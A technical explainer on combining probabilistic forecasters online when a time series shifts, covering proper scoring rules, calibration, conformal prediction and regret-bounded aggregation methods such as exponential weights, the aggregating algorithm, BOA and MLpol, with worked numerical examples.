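# Combining Probabilistic Forecasters Online When a Time Series Changes

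## Probabilistic forecasts, their scores, and what changes when the data shift

Online forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same time series into one and revises how it combines them each time a new outcome arrives. For example, a grid operator may run four models of tomorrow's electricity demand, or a weather service may have several simulations of tomorrow's wind. One model is often better than the rest for a while and then loses its advantage, because the series has changed or someone has changed the model. Unlike a combination with fixed weights, an online combination tries to adjust to these changes, but it sometimes responds to differences in accuracy that are due to luck.

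Most of the forecasts considered here are probabilistic. A farmer can read the chance of frost from a distribution over tomorrow's temperatures, but not from a single forecast of 20 degrees. Distributions are harder to judge than single numbers because each can be compared with only one outcome. Much of the theory deals with this difficulty and with what happens to a method's guarantees when the future stops resembling the past.

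### One round of forecasting

In round t, each of K forecasters issues a distribution for the next value, Y_t, using only information available at the end of round t − 1. A forecaster can be a statistical model, a physical simulation, a neural network or a person; researchers in online learning call all of them experts. An aggregator assigns each forecast a weight and takes the weighted average. A corrector may then adjust the combined forecast, for instance by moving it up two degrees or widening it by a fifth. The user acts on the result before the outcome y_t arrives. Every forecast then receives a score, and the aggregator computes new weights and the corrector a new adjustment for the next round.

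The weights are usually non-negative and sum to one, a restriction set out in *CRPS Learning* (Berrisch and Ziel, 2021). The simple average, which gives each of the K forecasters a weight of 1/K, is a special case. Berrisch and Ziel also distinguish batch learners, which may use the whole record at each update, from online learners, which need only the latest forecasts, the latest outcome and the current weights. Online learners tend to be much faster. Sometimes the two are versions of the same method, as with ordinary least squares and its online version, recursive least squares. In both cases, the weights for round t may depend on outcomes only up to t − 1. A backtest that uses y_t to set the weights for round t will make almost any aggregator look better than it is.

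Aggregators and correctors both use past errors. An aggregator compares forecasters with one another and can only change how much weight each one gets. A corrector adjusts a single forecast based on that forecast's past errors, and can move it to values that no forecaster predicted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) presents a corrector that works with any model that produces point forecasts or quantiles. It extends adaptive conformal inference, which widens its prediction intervals after an outcome falls outside them and narrows them after an outcome falls inside.

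Forecasts reach the aggregator in several forms. The most complete is the cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability of an outcome at or below x. Many forecasters report quantiles instead. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times in ten, and the percentiles from 1 to 99 are a popular way to describe a whole distribution. Weather services typically run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and report the list of resulting values, called an ensemble, whose values are its members. To score an ensemble, *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) turns it into a distribution function with a step at each member.

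An interval carries less information. The 5% and 95% quantiles bound a central interval with a nominal level of 90%. An ensemble of M members also gives an interval, from its lowest member to its highest. If the outcome behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to fall into any of the M + 1 gaps around and between the members, and two of those gaps lie outside the range. The range therefore has a nominal level of (M − 1)/(M + 1). *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks* (2023) assesses its intervals at this level. For a three-member ensemble, the level is only 50%.

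### Scoring a distribution

A score turns a forecast and an outcome into one number. In this report lower is always better, so a score is a loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign, so anyone copying formulas between papers should check the sign convention.

The Brier score, the oldest of the common scores, is for yes-or-no events. If the forecast probability is p, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the loss is (p − y)². A score is proper if a forecaster can never lower the expected loss by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report raises it. The Brier score is strictly proper. For example, a forecaster who believes that the probability of rain is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 when reporting 0.7 and 0.30 when reporting 1. The absolute difference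 |p − y| is not proper, because the same forecaster would have an expected loss of 0.42 when reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 when reporting 1, and so would do better by exaggerating.

Improper scores can look reasonable. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. A forecaster minimises it by reporting zero variance, however uncertain the outcome is. They also warn that skill scores, which express a score relative to that of a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

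For continuous outcomes, the log score is −log p(y), where p is the forecast density and y is the observed value. It is strictly proper, but it needs a density, which a raw ensemble does not have, and it grows very quickly when an outcome is far in the tail. The pinball loss scores a forecast of a single quantile. For a forecast q of the quantile at level γ, the loss is γ(y − q) if the outcome is above q and (1 − γ)(q − y) if it is at or below q. With γ = 0.9 and q = 22, an outcome of 23 gives a loss of 0.9 and an outcome of 21 gives a loss of 0.1. Because of this asymmetry, the best forecast is the value that only one outcome in ten exceeds.

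The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution function:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, so the score is the squared gap between the forecast's distribution function and that of a perfect forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give an equivalent form that is easier to compute: the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast.

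If an ensemble has members 18, 20 and 22 and the outcome is 23, the members miss by 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3. There are nine ordered pairs of members, counting each member paired with itself. Their distances add up to 16, so the average distance is 1.778 and half of it is 0.889. The CRPS is 3 − 0.889 = 2.111. The integral gives the same answer. The ensemble's distribution function is 1/3 between 18 and 20, 2/3 between 20 and 22, and 1 between 22 and 23. The perfect step function is 0 over this whole range, so integrating the squared gaps gives 2/9, 8/9 and 1, which add up to 2.111.

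The integrand at each threshold is a Brier score. For example, the ensemble gave a probability of 1/3 to a value above 21, and the observed value was above 21, so the integrand at 21 is (1/3 − 1)² = 4/9. The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels, and Berrisch and Ziel use this to let weights differ between the centre of a distribution and its tails.

Some software reports a different number for the same ensemble. *Swift* (2025), which describes a machine-learning weather model, uses a "fair" CRPS that leaves out pairs of a member with itself and divides by N(N − 1) instead of N². In the example this gives 3 − 1.333 = 1.667. The fair version estimates the score of the distribution the members were drawn from, while the plain version scores the three members themselves. Both are useful, but scores from one can't be meaningfully compared with scores from the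 other.

The CRPS is measured in the units of the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so probabilistic and single-number forecasts can be compared directly. It is also less sensitive to outliers than the log score. For a normal forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, moving the outcome from 30 to 40 raises the CRPS from 8.9 to 18.9 and the log score from 14.1 to 51.6. In an online system, where past losses set the weights, one such outcome can determine a forecaster's weight for a long time.

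Under a proper score, a forecaster optimizes its expected score by reporting the distribution it believes. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so propriety alone does not determine which of two such forecasters is better. Choosing the score is therefore part of designing an aggregator, and the choice should depend on how serious different errors are in the application.

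### Calibration, sharpness and regret

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecasts and does not depend on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated, and use a simulation to show why calibration alone is not enough.

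A simulation drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution in each of 10,000 rounds, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw μ and reported the outcome's exact distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always reported the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes respectively, so coverage does not distinguish the two. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower (3.29 against 4.65), and its average CRPS was lower (0.56 against 0.78).

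The usual diagnostic for calibration would not have shown the difference either. It is a histogram, over many rounds, of F_t(y_t), the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. The histogram is flat for a calibrated forecaster. A U shape often means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump often means that they are too wide, and a slope often means that they are biased. Gneiting and colleagues found essentially flat histograms for both of these forecasters and for two others with deliberate defects.

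Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator chosen in hindsight, so it means little unless the comparator is specified. The easiest comparator to match is the best single forecaster. A harder one is the best fixed mixture, the constant set of weights that would have scored best over the whole period. It can never do worse than the best single forecaster, because it could have put all its weight on that one. Berrisch and Ziel, who state these comparators in terms of expected loss, add the best linear combination, whose weights may be negative and need not sum to one. Dynamic regret uses a comparator that can change over time, and Gibbs and Candès work with regret over every time interval of a given width.

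Whether an aggregator has low regret on a changing series can depend heavily on the comparator. Suppose forecaster A issues the number 18 every round and forecaster B issues 22, while the outcome is 18 for fifty rounds and then 22 for fifty more. In absolute error, each forecaster loses 200 in total. So does every fixed weighted average of the two, because a weight that reduces the error in one half increases it by the same amount in the other. An aggregator that also loses 200 therefore has zero regret against the best fixed mixture, but a regret of 200 against a comparator that switches from A to B when the outcome changes.

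### What conformal prediction needs from the data

Stationarity and exchangeability are two senses in which data can keep behaving as before. A series is stationary when the joint distribution of a stretch of a given length is the same wherever the stretch begins. A sequence is exchangeable when reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from an urn, although those depend on one another. Daily temperatures with the seasonal cycle removed may be stationary, but they are not exchangeable, because warm days tend to follow warm days and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

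*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution shift as a change in the distribution of single observations. This definition covers most practical cases, but it misses changes in how observations depend on one another. For example, neighbouring values could be unrelated one year and strongly correlated the next, while the distribution of each value stays the same. The series is then no longer stationary, and a model that relied on the old pattern will forecast poorly.

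Exchangeability matters because it supports a remarkably general guarantee. Split conformal prediction attaches intervals to any model, in four steps.

1. Fit the model on one set of data and then leave it alone.
2. On n further points, the calibration set, compute the size of each error, |y − prediction|.
3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it q.
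4. For a new point, report the interval from the prediction − q to the prediction + q.

If the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, this interval contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α. If ties between errors have probability zero, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The lower bound holds even if the model is terrible, but the intervals will then be wide.

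*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) reproduces the short proof in full. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration error. Because the points are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among the old and new errors, so it is no larger than q with probability k/(n + 1). The choice of k makes this probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration points and a target of 90%, k is 90 and the coverage is 90/100. With fewer than nine points at the same target, k exceeds n, and only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee.

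The argument uses exchangeability only in the claim about ranks; the rest is counting. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains, this claim requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable given the data that trained the model. The training data can therefore come from a different period, as long as the calibration and test points meet this condition.

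The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. For independent data, Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage across these sets. With 99 calibration points and a 90% target, its standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a correctly built system may cover only 87% of outcomes in a long test.

Coverage can fall when the errors change. Suppose they are normal with mean zero, and the interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations either way, which covers 90%. If the standard deviation doubles and the interval stays the same, it reaches only 0.82 of the new standard deviations, and coverage falls to about 59%. The new error is no longer equally likely to take every rank, since it tends to be near the top of the list. More calibration data from the calm period would not help, because it would only estimate the wrong q more precisely. If instead the standard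 deviation stays the same but the forecasts acquire a bias of one standard deviation, coverage drops to about 74%.

Long averages hide such failures. After 900 rounds at 90% and 100 rounds at 59%, overall coverage is still about 87%.

Dependence between rounds is a milder problem than a shift. Stocker and colleagues show that, for stationary series in which the influence of the past fades quickly, split conformal coverage falls short of its target by at most a small amount, which depends on the size of the calibration set and on how quickly that influence fades. They say such results offer limited protection against shifts. Volatile markets are hard to classify as one problem or the other. Stocker and colleagues give the example of stock returns, where turbulent days cluster and an interval calibrated on calm days is too narrow in a turbulent spell. They attribute this to a change in the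 distribution of the errors. If the volatility process is stationary, however, only the distribution given the recent past changes, while the long-run distribution stays the same. A long enough calibration set could then produce correct coverage on average, with too many misses in every crisis and too few in between.

### Two kinds of shift

When a combined forecast gets worse, the first question is whether the forecasters' relative performance has changed or they have all become worse together.

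A relative shift changes which forecaster is best. For example, one model may start to drift when a data feed breaks, or a model that handles cold weather well may start to outperform the others in November. Some forecaster in the pool is still good, so moving weight towards it solves the problem.

With a shared shift no such forecaster exists. Write each point forecast as the outcome, plus an error b that all forecasters have in common, plus an error e_k of forecaster k alone. The weighted average is then

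y + b + (w_1 e_1 + … + w_K e_K)

because the weights multiplying b sum to one. Whatever the weights are, b comes through whole. If three forecasters miss by −1, 0 and +1, and a change in the measuring instrument adds 5 to every error, the misses become 4, 5 and 6, and no average with non-negative weights can miss by less than 4. Negative weights could cancel the error in one round (five times the first forecast minus four times the second would do it), but they would also multiply the forecasters' individual noise. The sensible remedy is to subtract 5, which is a corrector's job.

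The same is true of shared errors in spread. If every forecaster reports a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, every weighted average of their forecasts is that same distribution, which is too narrow if the true standard deviation is now 4. Because the series has become harder to predict, no adjustment will bring the losses back to their old level, but a corrector can still widen the distributions until they are calibrated again.

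The record of losses helps to tell the cases apart. If the gaps between forecasters open or change sign, reweighting can help. If all the losses rise together while the gaps stay the same, reweighting will achieve little, and the signed errors and the coverage will show whether the problem is bias or spread. Regret will not reveal a shared error, since such an error raises the losses of both the algorithm and its comparator. Real changes often combine the two cases. A heatwave may make every demand model forecast too low, and those without a temperature input lowest of all, so reweighting and correcting the shared error can both help.

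It also matters how the change unfolds over time. Stocker and colleagues distinguish abrupt breaks, gradual drift and periodic patterns. Gradual drift suits a method with a steady, moderate memory, because last month's data are slightly out of date and last year's more so. An abrupt break makes nearly all of the record misleading at once. Their example is a website whose traffic permanently triples after a viral video, which leaves every forecast calibrated on the earlier months far too low.

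Even a perfect method needs some rounds to detect a break, because a few misses are normal. In ten independent rounds with 90% intervals, four or more misses occur about 1% of the time if the forecaster is calibrated, and about 64% of the time if the standard deviation of the errors has doubled. An alarm set at four misses would rarely be false, but it would fail to detect more than a third of such breaks in their first ten rounds. A lower threshold would detect more of them but cause more false alarms.

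When past conditions return, the most useful evidence about which forecaster to trust may be data from the last time they occurred. For example, a method that quickly discounts old data will adapt as summer turns to winter, but by the next winter it will have lost what it learned a year earlier and will have to learn it again.

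## Weighting forecasters by their past scores

Aggregators spread their weight over several forecasters and move it gradually because following the leader, which means issuing the forecast of whichever forecaster has the lowest total loss so far, can perform badly. Suppose A loses 0.5 in round 1 while B loses nothing. After that, B loses 1 in each even round, A loses 1 in each odd round, and the other forecaster loses nothing. From round 2 on, the leader is always the forecaster about to lose 1. Over 100 rounds each forecaster loses about 50, while an aggregator that follows the leader loses at least 99.

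### Exponential weights

The exponential-weights algorithm starts with a weight of 1/N on each of N forecasters (K above). After every round it multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks with the forecaster's loss, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

w_{k,t+1} = w_{k,t} exp(−η ℓ_{k,t}) / Σ_j w_{j,t} exp(−η ℓ_{j,t})

Here ℓ_{k,t} is the loss of forecaster k in round t, and η is the learning rate. After t rounds the weight is proportional to exp(−η L_{k,t}), where L_{k,t} is the forecaster's total loss so far. Adding the same loss to every forecaster leaves the weights unchanged, so only differences in total loss matter. With η = 0.1, a forecaster whose total is 10 lower than another's has e (about 2.7) times its weight.

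The regret bound holds for any loss that is bounded and convex. Convexity means that the loss of a weighted average forecast is never above the weighted average of the losses, which is true of squared and absolute error, the pinball loss and the CRPS. Take losses between 0 and 1. The proof follows one quantity, often called the potential:

W_t = (1/N) Σ_k exp(−η L_{k,t})

The total weight W_t starts at W_0 = 1 and shrinks as losses accumulate. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) is the standard reference for the argument, and *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) uses the same steps.

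1. By convexity, the combined forecast's loss in round t is at most the weighted average loss, Σ_k w_{k,t} ℓ_{k,t}.
2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, implies that this average is at most −(1/η) ln Σ_k w_{k,t} exp(−η ℓ_{k,t}) + η/8. The η/8 is the most that the spread of losses between 0 and 1 can cost in one round.
3. The sum inside the logarithm equals W_t / W_{t−1}. When the logarithms are added over all rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and leave −(1/η) ln W_T.
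4. W_T is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them, (1/N) exp(−η L_{k,T}). Therefore −(1/η) ln W_T is at most L_{k,T} + (ln N)/η.

Together these steps bound the regret to every forecaster, including the best:

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term grows as η shrinks, because the algorithm is slower to leave bad forecasters, and the second grows with η, because the algorithm reacts more to noise. The two are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound is √((T/2) ln N). With three forecasters and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.09 and the regret is at most 23.4, or 0.023 per round. If the losses range from 0 to c instead, the best η is c times smaller and the bound is c times larger. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this version of the theorem.

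This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, lets the rate fall over time as √(4 ln N / t) and proves a regret of at most √(T ln N) for every T, which is √2 times the bound for known T. Consecutive rounds now use different rates, so the logarithms in the proof no longer cancel exactly. *A consistent deterministic regression tree for non-parametric prediction of time series* (2014) handles this with Jensen's inequality, which works because the rate only falls.

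For some losses, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows like √T. Suppose one forecaster always says 0, another always says 1, and a fair coin decides the outcome. Under absolute error, any forecast between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of 1/2 per round, or T/2 over T rounds. The expected total loss of whichever forecaster did better is about 0.4√T lower. The pinball loss at the median is half the absolute error, so an algorithm that combines median forecasts can't avoid √T regret either.

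Under the Brier score, by contrast, a forecast of 1/2 on the same coin loses 1/4 every round, while each forecaster loses 1/2 on average. The score's curvature favors hedging enough that the mixture beats both forecasters, even the luckier one. Vovk's aggregating algorithm uses this curvature.

### The aggregating algorithm

The aggregating algorithm, which Vladimir Vovk introduced in 1990, updates its weights in the same way as exponential weights. What differs is how it turns the weighted forecasts into one. Before the outcome arrives, it works out for every possible outcome y

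g_t(y) = −(1/η) ln Σ_k w_{k,t} exp(−η ℓ(f_{k,t}, y))

where f_{k,t} is the forecast of forecaster k. This is an exponential average of the losses the forecasters would suffer if y occurred. It is never above their ordinary weighted average, and it leans towards the smaller losses. A loss is η-mixable if, for any forecasts and any weights, some single forecast f satisfies ℓ(f, y) ≤ g_t(y) for all y at once. The aggregating algorithm issues such a forecast.

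At the outcome that occurs, g_t(y_t) equals −(1/η) ln(W_t / W_{t−1}), so summing over rounds shows that the total loss is at most −(1/η) ln W_T. By step 4 above, that is at most L_{k,T} + (ln N)/η. The regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η for any number of rounds. Mixability replaces steps 1 and 2, which removes the η/8 added per round. The best η for this bound is the largest one for which the loss is mixable, so we can choose it without knowing T.

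The log score is the simplest case. It is mixable with η = 1, and the weighted average of the forecasters' densities satisfies the mixability inequality with equality. The update multiplies each forecaster's weight by the density that forecaster gave to the outcome, which is Bayes' rule. The regret is at most ln N, even though the log score has no upper limit.

For most other losses, finding f takes some work, and the rule that does it is called the substitution function. Take the Brier score, which is mixable for η up to 2. The forecast is a probability p, and it has to satisfy two inequalities, p² ≤ g(0) and (1 − p)² ≤ g(1). Raising p makes the first harder to satisfy and the second easier. The substitution function picks the p at which both have the same slack:

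p = 1/2 + (g(0) − g(1))/2

This probability satisfies both inequalities whenever any probability does. At η = 2, the regret is at most (ln N)/2. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) obtains the same constant with a different method, and its bound still holds if the forecasters see the aggregator's forecast and refine their own in response.

If the loss is exp-concave, which is a stronger condition than mixability, the ordinary weighted average can serve as f and the bound is still constant. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives permitted rates of up to 1 for the log score but only up to 1/2 for the Brier score. Under the Brier score, using the weighted average makes the bound four times larger than the one from mixability.

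### Combining distributions under the CRPS

*Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2019) extended this to whole distributions. If all outcomes and forecasts lie in a known interval [a, b], the CRPS is mixable with η = 2/(b − a). With N forecasters, the regret to the best one is therefore at most ((b − a)/2) ln N, however long the series.

Their proof replaces the integral of Brier scores that makes up the CRPS with a sum over d evenly spaced thresholds. The loss at a single threshold is mixable with η = 2. Each forecaster has only one weight for all d thresholds, and Hölder's inequality gives η = 2/d for the sum of their losses. Each loss is multiplied by the spacing between thresholds, (b − a)/d, and multiplying a loss by a constant divides its permitted η by that constant. The scaled sum is therefore mixable with η = 2/(b − a) for any d, and the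 result for the CRPS follows as the grid becomes finer.

The combined distribution function applies the Brier substitution at every value u:

F(u) = 1/2 − (1/4) ln [ Σ_k w_k exp(−2 F_k(u)²) / Σ_k w_k exp(−2 (1 − F_k(u))²) ]

The result is a valid distribution function. The rate of 2 in the formula applies to a single threshold, while the weights w_k change at the slower rate of 2/(b − a).

For three forecasters of temperatures between −10 and 40 degrees, the bound is 25 × ln 3, or about 27.5 degrees in total. Over ten years of daily forecasts, that averages less than 0.01 degrees a day. But the learning rate is only 0.04, so a forecaster whose CRPS is half a degree lower than another's every day takes about 35 days to double its relative weight. Setting a and b very far apart to be safe makes the weights change even more slowly.

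With the plain weighted average of the distribution functions, V'yugin and Trunov have to lower the rate to 1/(2(b − a)), which raises the bound to 2(b − a) ln N. The two bounds differ by a factor of four, but they cover the worst possible series, and few real series come close to it. The measured differences are much smaller. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2021) compares the two methods on a synthetic series that switches between three generating distributions. When neither method had a forgetting mechanism, the aggregating algorithm's total loss was 1.6% below that of the weighted average. Its loss was also slightly lower throughout on hourly electricity demand.

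### Three forecasters over three rounds

Suppose a river gauge reads between 0 and 4 metres, so η = 2/4 = 0.5. Each of three forecasters repeats its own two-member ensemble every round: A has members at 1 and 2 metres, B at 2 and 3, and C at 1 and 3. All three distribution functions are 0 below 1 metre and 1 above 3 metres, so they differ only between those heights. The gauge reads 3 metres in the first two rounds and 1 metre in the third.

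| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Combined F from 1 to 2 m | Combined F from 2 to 3 m | Outcome | CRPS of A, B, C | CRPS of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.624 | 3 m | 1.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.244, 0.402, 0.355 | 0.349 | 0.589 | 3 m | 1.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.171, 0.466, 0.363 | 0.322 | 0.562 | 1 m | 0.25, 1.25, 0.50 | 0.652 |

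In round 1, between 1 and 2 metres, the forecasters' distribution functions are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Their plain average is 0.333, and the substitution formula gives 0.376. The outcome is 3 metres, so the perfect step function is 0 from 1 to 3 metres, and the combination's CRPS is 0.376² + 0.624² = 0.531. The update then multiplies the three weights by exp(−0.625), exp(−0.125) and exp(−0.25), or 0.535, 0.882 and 0.779, and rescaling the results gives the weights for round 2.

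After three rounds the forecasters' total losses are 2.75, 1.75 and 1.50. C has the lowest total because it avoided large losses, although it never had the lowest loss in a round. The combination's total is 1.65. The exponential averages g_t(y_t) add up to 1.93, and the guaranteed upper limit, C's total plus 2 ln 3, is 3.70. The combination's regret is 0.15, against a bound of 2.20.

### Methods that set their own learning rates

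The learning rates so far are set for the worst case, using the horizon or the range of the losses. The regret bound grows by η/8 per round even when all the forecasters do equally well and their weights make no difference. Second-order methods replace this term with one based on the squared excess loss, which they compute from the losses observed each round. The excess loss r_{k,t} is forecaster k's loss in round t minus the weighted average loss of all the forecasters in that round.

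Bernstein online aggregation, or BOA, is due to Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*. In its basic form it multiplies each weight by

exp(−η r_{k,t} − η² r_{k,t}²)

and rescales. Without the squared term this would be exponential weights. The squared term penalises a forecaster for differing from the average in either direction. Take η = 0.5 and a forecaster that alternates between losing 1 more and 1 less than the average. Exponential weights would leave it where it started after every two rounds, while BOA cuts its weight by a factor of 0.61 before rescaling. In effect BOA wants stronger evidence before it trusts an erratic forecaster.

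The proof is short. For any x ≥ −1/2, exp(x − x²) ≤ 1 + x. With x = −η r_{k,t}, each multiplier is at most 1 − η r_{k,t}. The weighted average of the excess losses is zero by definition, so the weighted average of the multipliers is at most 1, and the sum of the unscaled weights never rises above its starting value of 1. Each forecaster's own unscaled weight is therefore at most 1 as well, which rearranges to

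regret to forecaster k ≤ (ln N)/η + η Σ_t r_{k,t}²

provided that η r_{k,t} never exceeds 1/2. The best η now depends on k, since some forecasters differ from the average more than others. Wintenberger's fully adaptive version therefore gives each forecaster its own rate:

η_{k,t} = min{ 1/E_{k,t}, √(ln N / Σ_{s≤t} r_{k,s}²) }

E_{k,t} is a power of two at least twice as large as any excess loss of that forecaster so far, so the user doesn't have to supply a range. The new weight is proportional to η_{k,t} exp(−η_{k,t} S_{k,t}), where S_{k,t} sums half of r(1 + ηr) from each round, plus a penalty in rounds where an excess loss is too large for the current rate. The proof needs the factor η_{k,t} in front when the rates differ. The regret to forecaster k is then of order √(ln N × Σ_t r_{k,t}²), plus a term for the range, with factors that grow like ln ln T, which is only 2.6 after a million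 rounds. Berrisch and Ziel chose BOA for combining distributions because Wintenberger designed it for random data, and they regard the ln ln T as a small loss.

MLpol, from Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, does without exponentials. It keeps the regret to each forecaster so far, R_k, and sets

w_k proportional to η_k × max(R_k, 0), with η_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_s r_{k,s}²)

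MLpol gives weight only to forecasters that have done better than the aggregator so far, and more weight the larger their lead. It has no parameters to tune, but the losses must be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On the river data, with the CRPS divided by 4, MLpol starts from equal weights and after one round gives A, B and C weights of 0, 0.71 and 0.29. The aggregating algorithm still gives A a weight of 0.24 at that point.

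To see why MLpol works, consider the sum over forecasters of η_k max(R_k, 0)². When one more round changes each R_k by −r_{k,t}, the square expands into the old value, a cross term and η_k r_{k,t}². The cross terms add up to a multiple of Σ_k w_k r_{k,t}, which is zero. Only the squared terms remain, and for each forecaster they add up to at most 1 + ln(1 + T) over the whole series. It follows that

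R_k ≤ √( N (1 + ln(1 + T)) (1 + Σ_t r_{k,t}²) )

MLpol's weakness is that its bound grows with √N, while BOA's grows with √(ln N). The difference hardly matters with three forecasters, but with a hundred the factors are 10 and 2.1. Gaillard and colleagues also give a multiplicative method, ML-Prod, whose bound depends on ln N, and they present MLpol as simpler to analyze.

These bounds help when the series is easier than the worst case. Gaillard and colleagues prove that if the losses are independent draws from one distribution and one forecaster is better than every other by at least α on average, a second-order bound of the √(ln N) type with constant factors implies a constant expected regret of order (ln N)/α. As weight moves to the best forecaster, the difference between the aggregator's loss and that forecaster's loss shrinks, so the bound stops growing. The aggregator does not require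 advance knowledge that these conditions hold, and it keeps its worst-case guarantee if they do not.

The ln ln T factors have proved hard to remove. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) finds them in Gaillard and colleagues' method and in a 2026 variant of Squint, a close relative of BOA that averages over many learning rates instead of computing one. For someone building a forecasting system, these factors are a theoretical concern, and the dependence on N is more likely to matter.

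### The gradient trick

All these bounds compare the aggregator with the best single forecaster. The best fixed mixture is often much better, and an aggregator that uses only each forecaster's own loss may never match it. Suppose A forecasts 18 and B forecasts 22, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the outcome is 20. Both forecasters have a squared error of 4, so exponential weighting leaves the weights unchanged and the combined forecast stays at 18.4, while equal weights would have given 20.

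The gradient trick replaces the loss of forecaster k with a pseudo-loss, which is the slope of the loss at the combined forecast times forecaster k's own forecast. This scores each forecaster by the direction in which it moves the combined forecast. In the example, the slope of the squared error at 18.4 is 2 × (18.4 − 20) = −3.2. The pseudo-losses are −57.6 for A and −70.4 for B, so weight moves to B. If the outcome stays at 20, weight keeps moving to B until the combined forecast is near 20 and the slope is near zero.

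The proof needs only convexity. A convex loss lies above its tangent, so the aggregator's loss minus that of any mixture q is at most the slope times the difference between the two forecasts. That product is the average, with weights q, of the aggregator's regrets to the single forecasters in pseudo-losses. Since an average cannot exceed its largest element, a bound on the regret to the best single forecaster in pseudo-losses also bounds the true regret to the best fixed mixture. Any of the algorithms for bounded losses can provide the first bound. Wintenberger uses this trick, as do Gaillard and colleagues.

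Pseudo-losses are linear in the forecast, so they lack the curvature that made constant regret possible, and the general bounds are again of order √T. Wintenberger gives √((ln N)/T) per round as the optimal rate against mixtures for independent data when N is larger than √T. Second-order methods partly make up for this. For squared error, the squared slope of the loss is four times the loss, and *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) points out that MLpol's regret bound is therefore small whenever the combined forecast is accurate.

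For the CRPS, Thorey, Mallet and Baudin (2017), in *Online learning with the Continuous Ranked Probability Score for ensemble forecasting*, derive a pseudo-loss that lets the weights compete with the best fixed mixture. Apart from terms that are the same for every forecaster, it is

E|X_k − y| − Σ_j w_j E|X_k − X_j|

where X_k is a draw from forecaster k's distribution, and X_j is an independent draw from forecaster j's. The first part penalises distance from the outcome. The second rewards distance from the rest of the pool, so a forecaster can earn weight by supplying spread that the others lack.

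### What the bounds assume

The regret bounds for these algorithms assume no probability distribution. Their proofs use only algebra on a sequence of forecasts and outcomes, and they hold for every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses to make the aggregator perform badly. The data need not be stationary or exchangeable, and the forecasters may be biased, overconfident or near copies of one another. These conditions are much weaker than those split conformal prediction needs, but the guarantee is also weaker. It limits only how much worse the aggregator can do than its comparator, so if every forecaster is poor, the aggregator may be poor too.

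Regret is computed from losses that have already occurred. Wintenberger shows that a second-order bound also limits the sum of expected losses, where each expectation is taken given the past. This result holds with high probability for any random process, however the rounds depend on each other, but it adds roughly a second term of squared excess losses to the bound.

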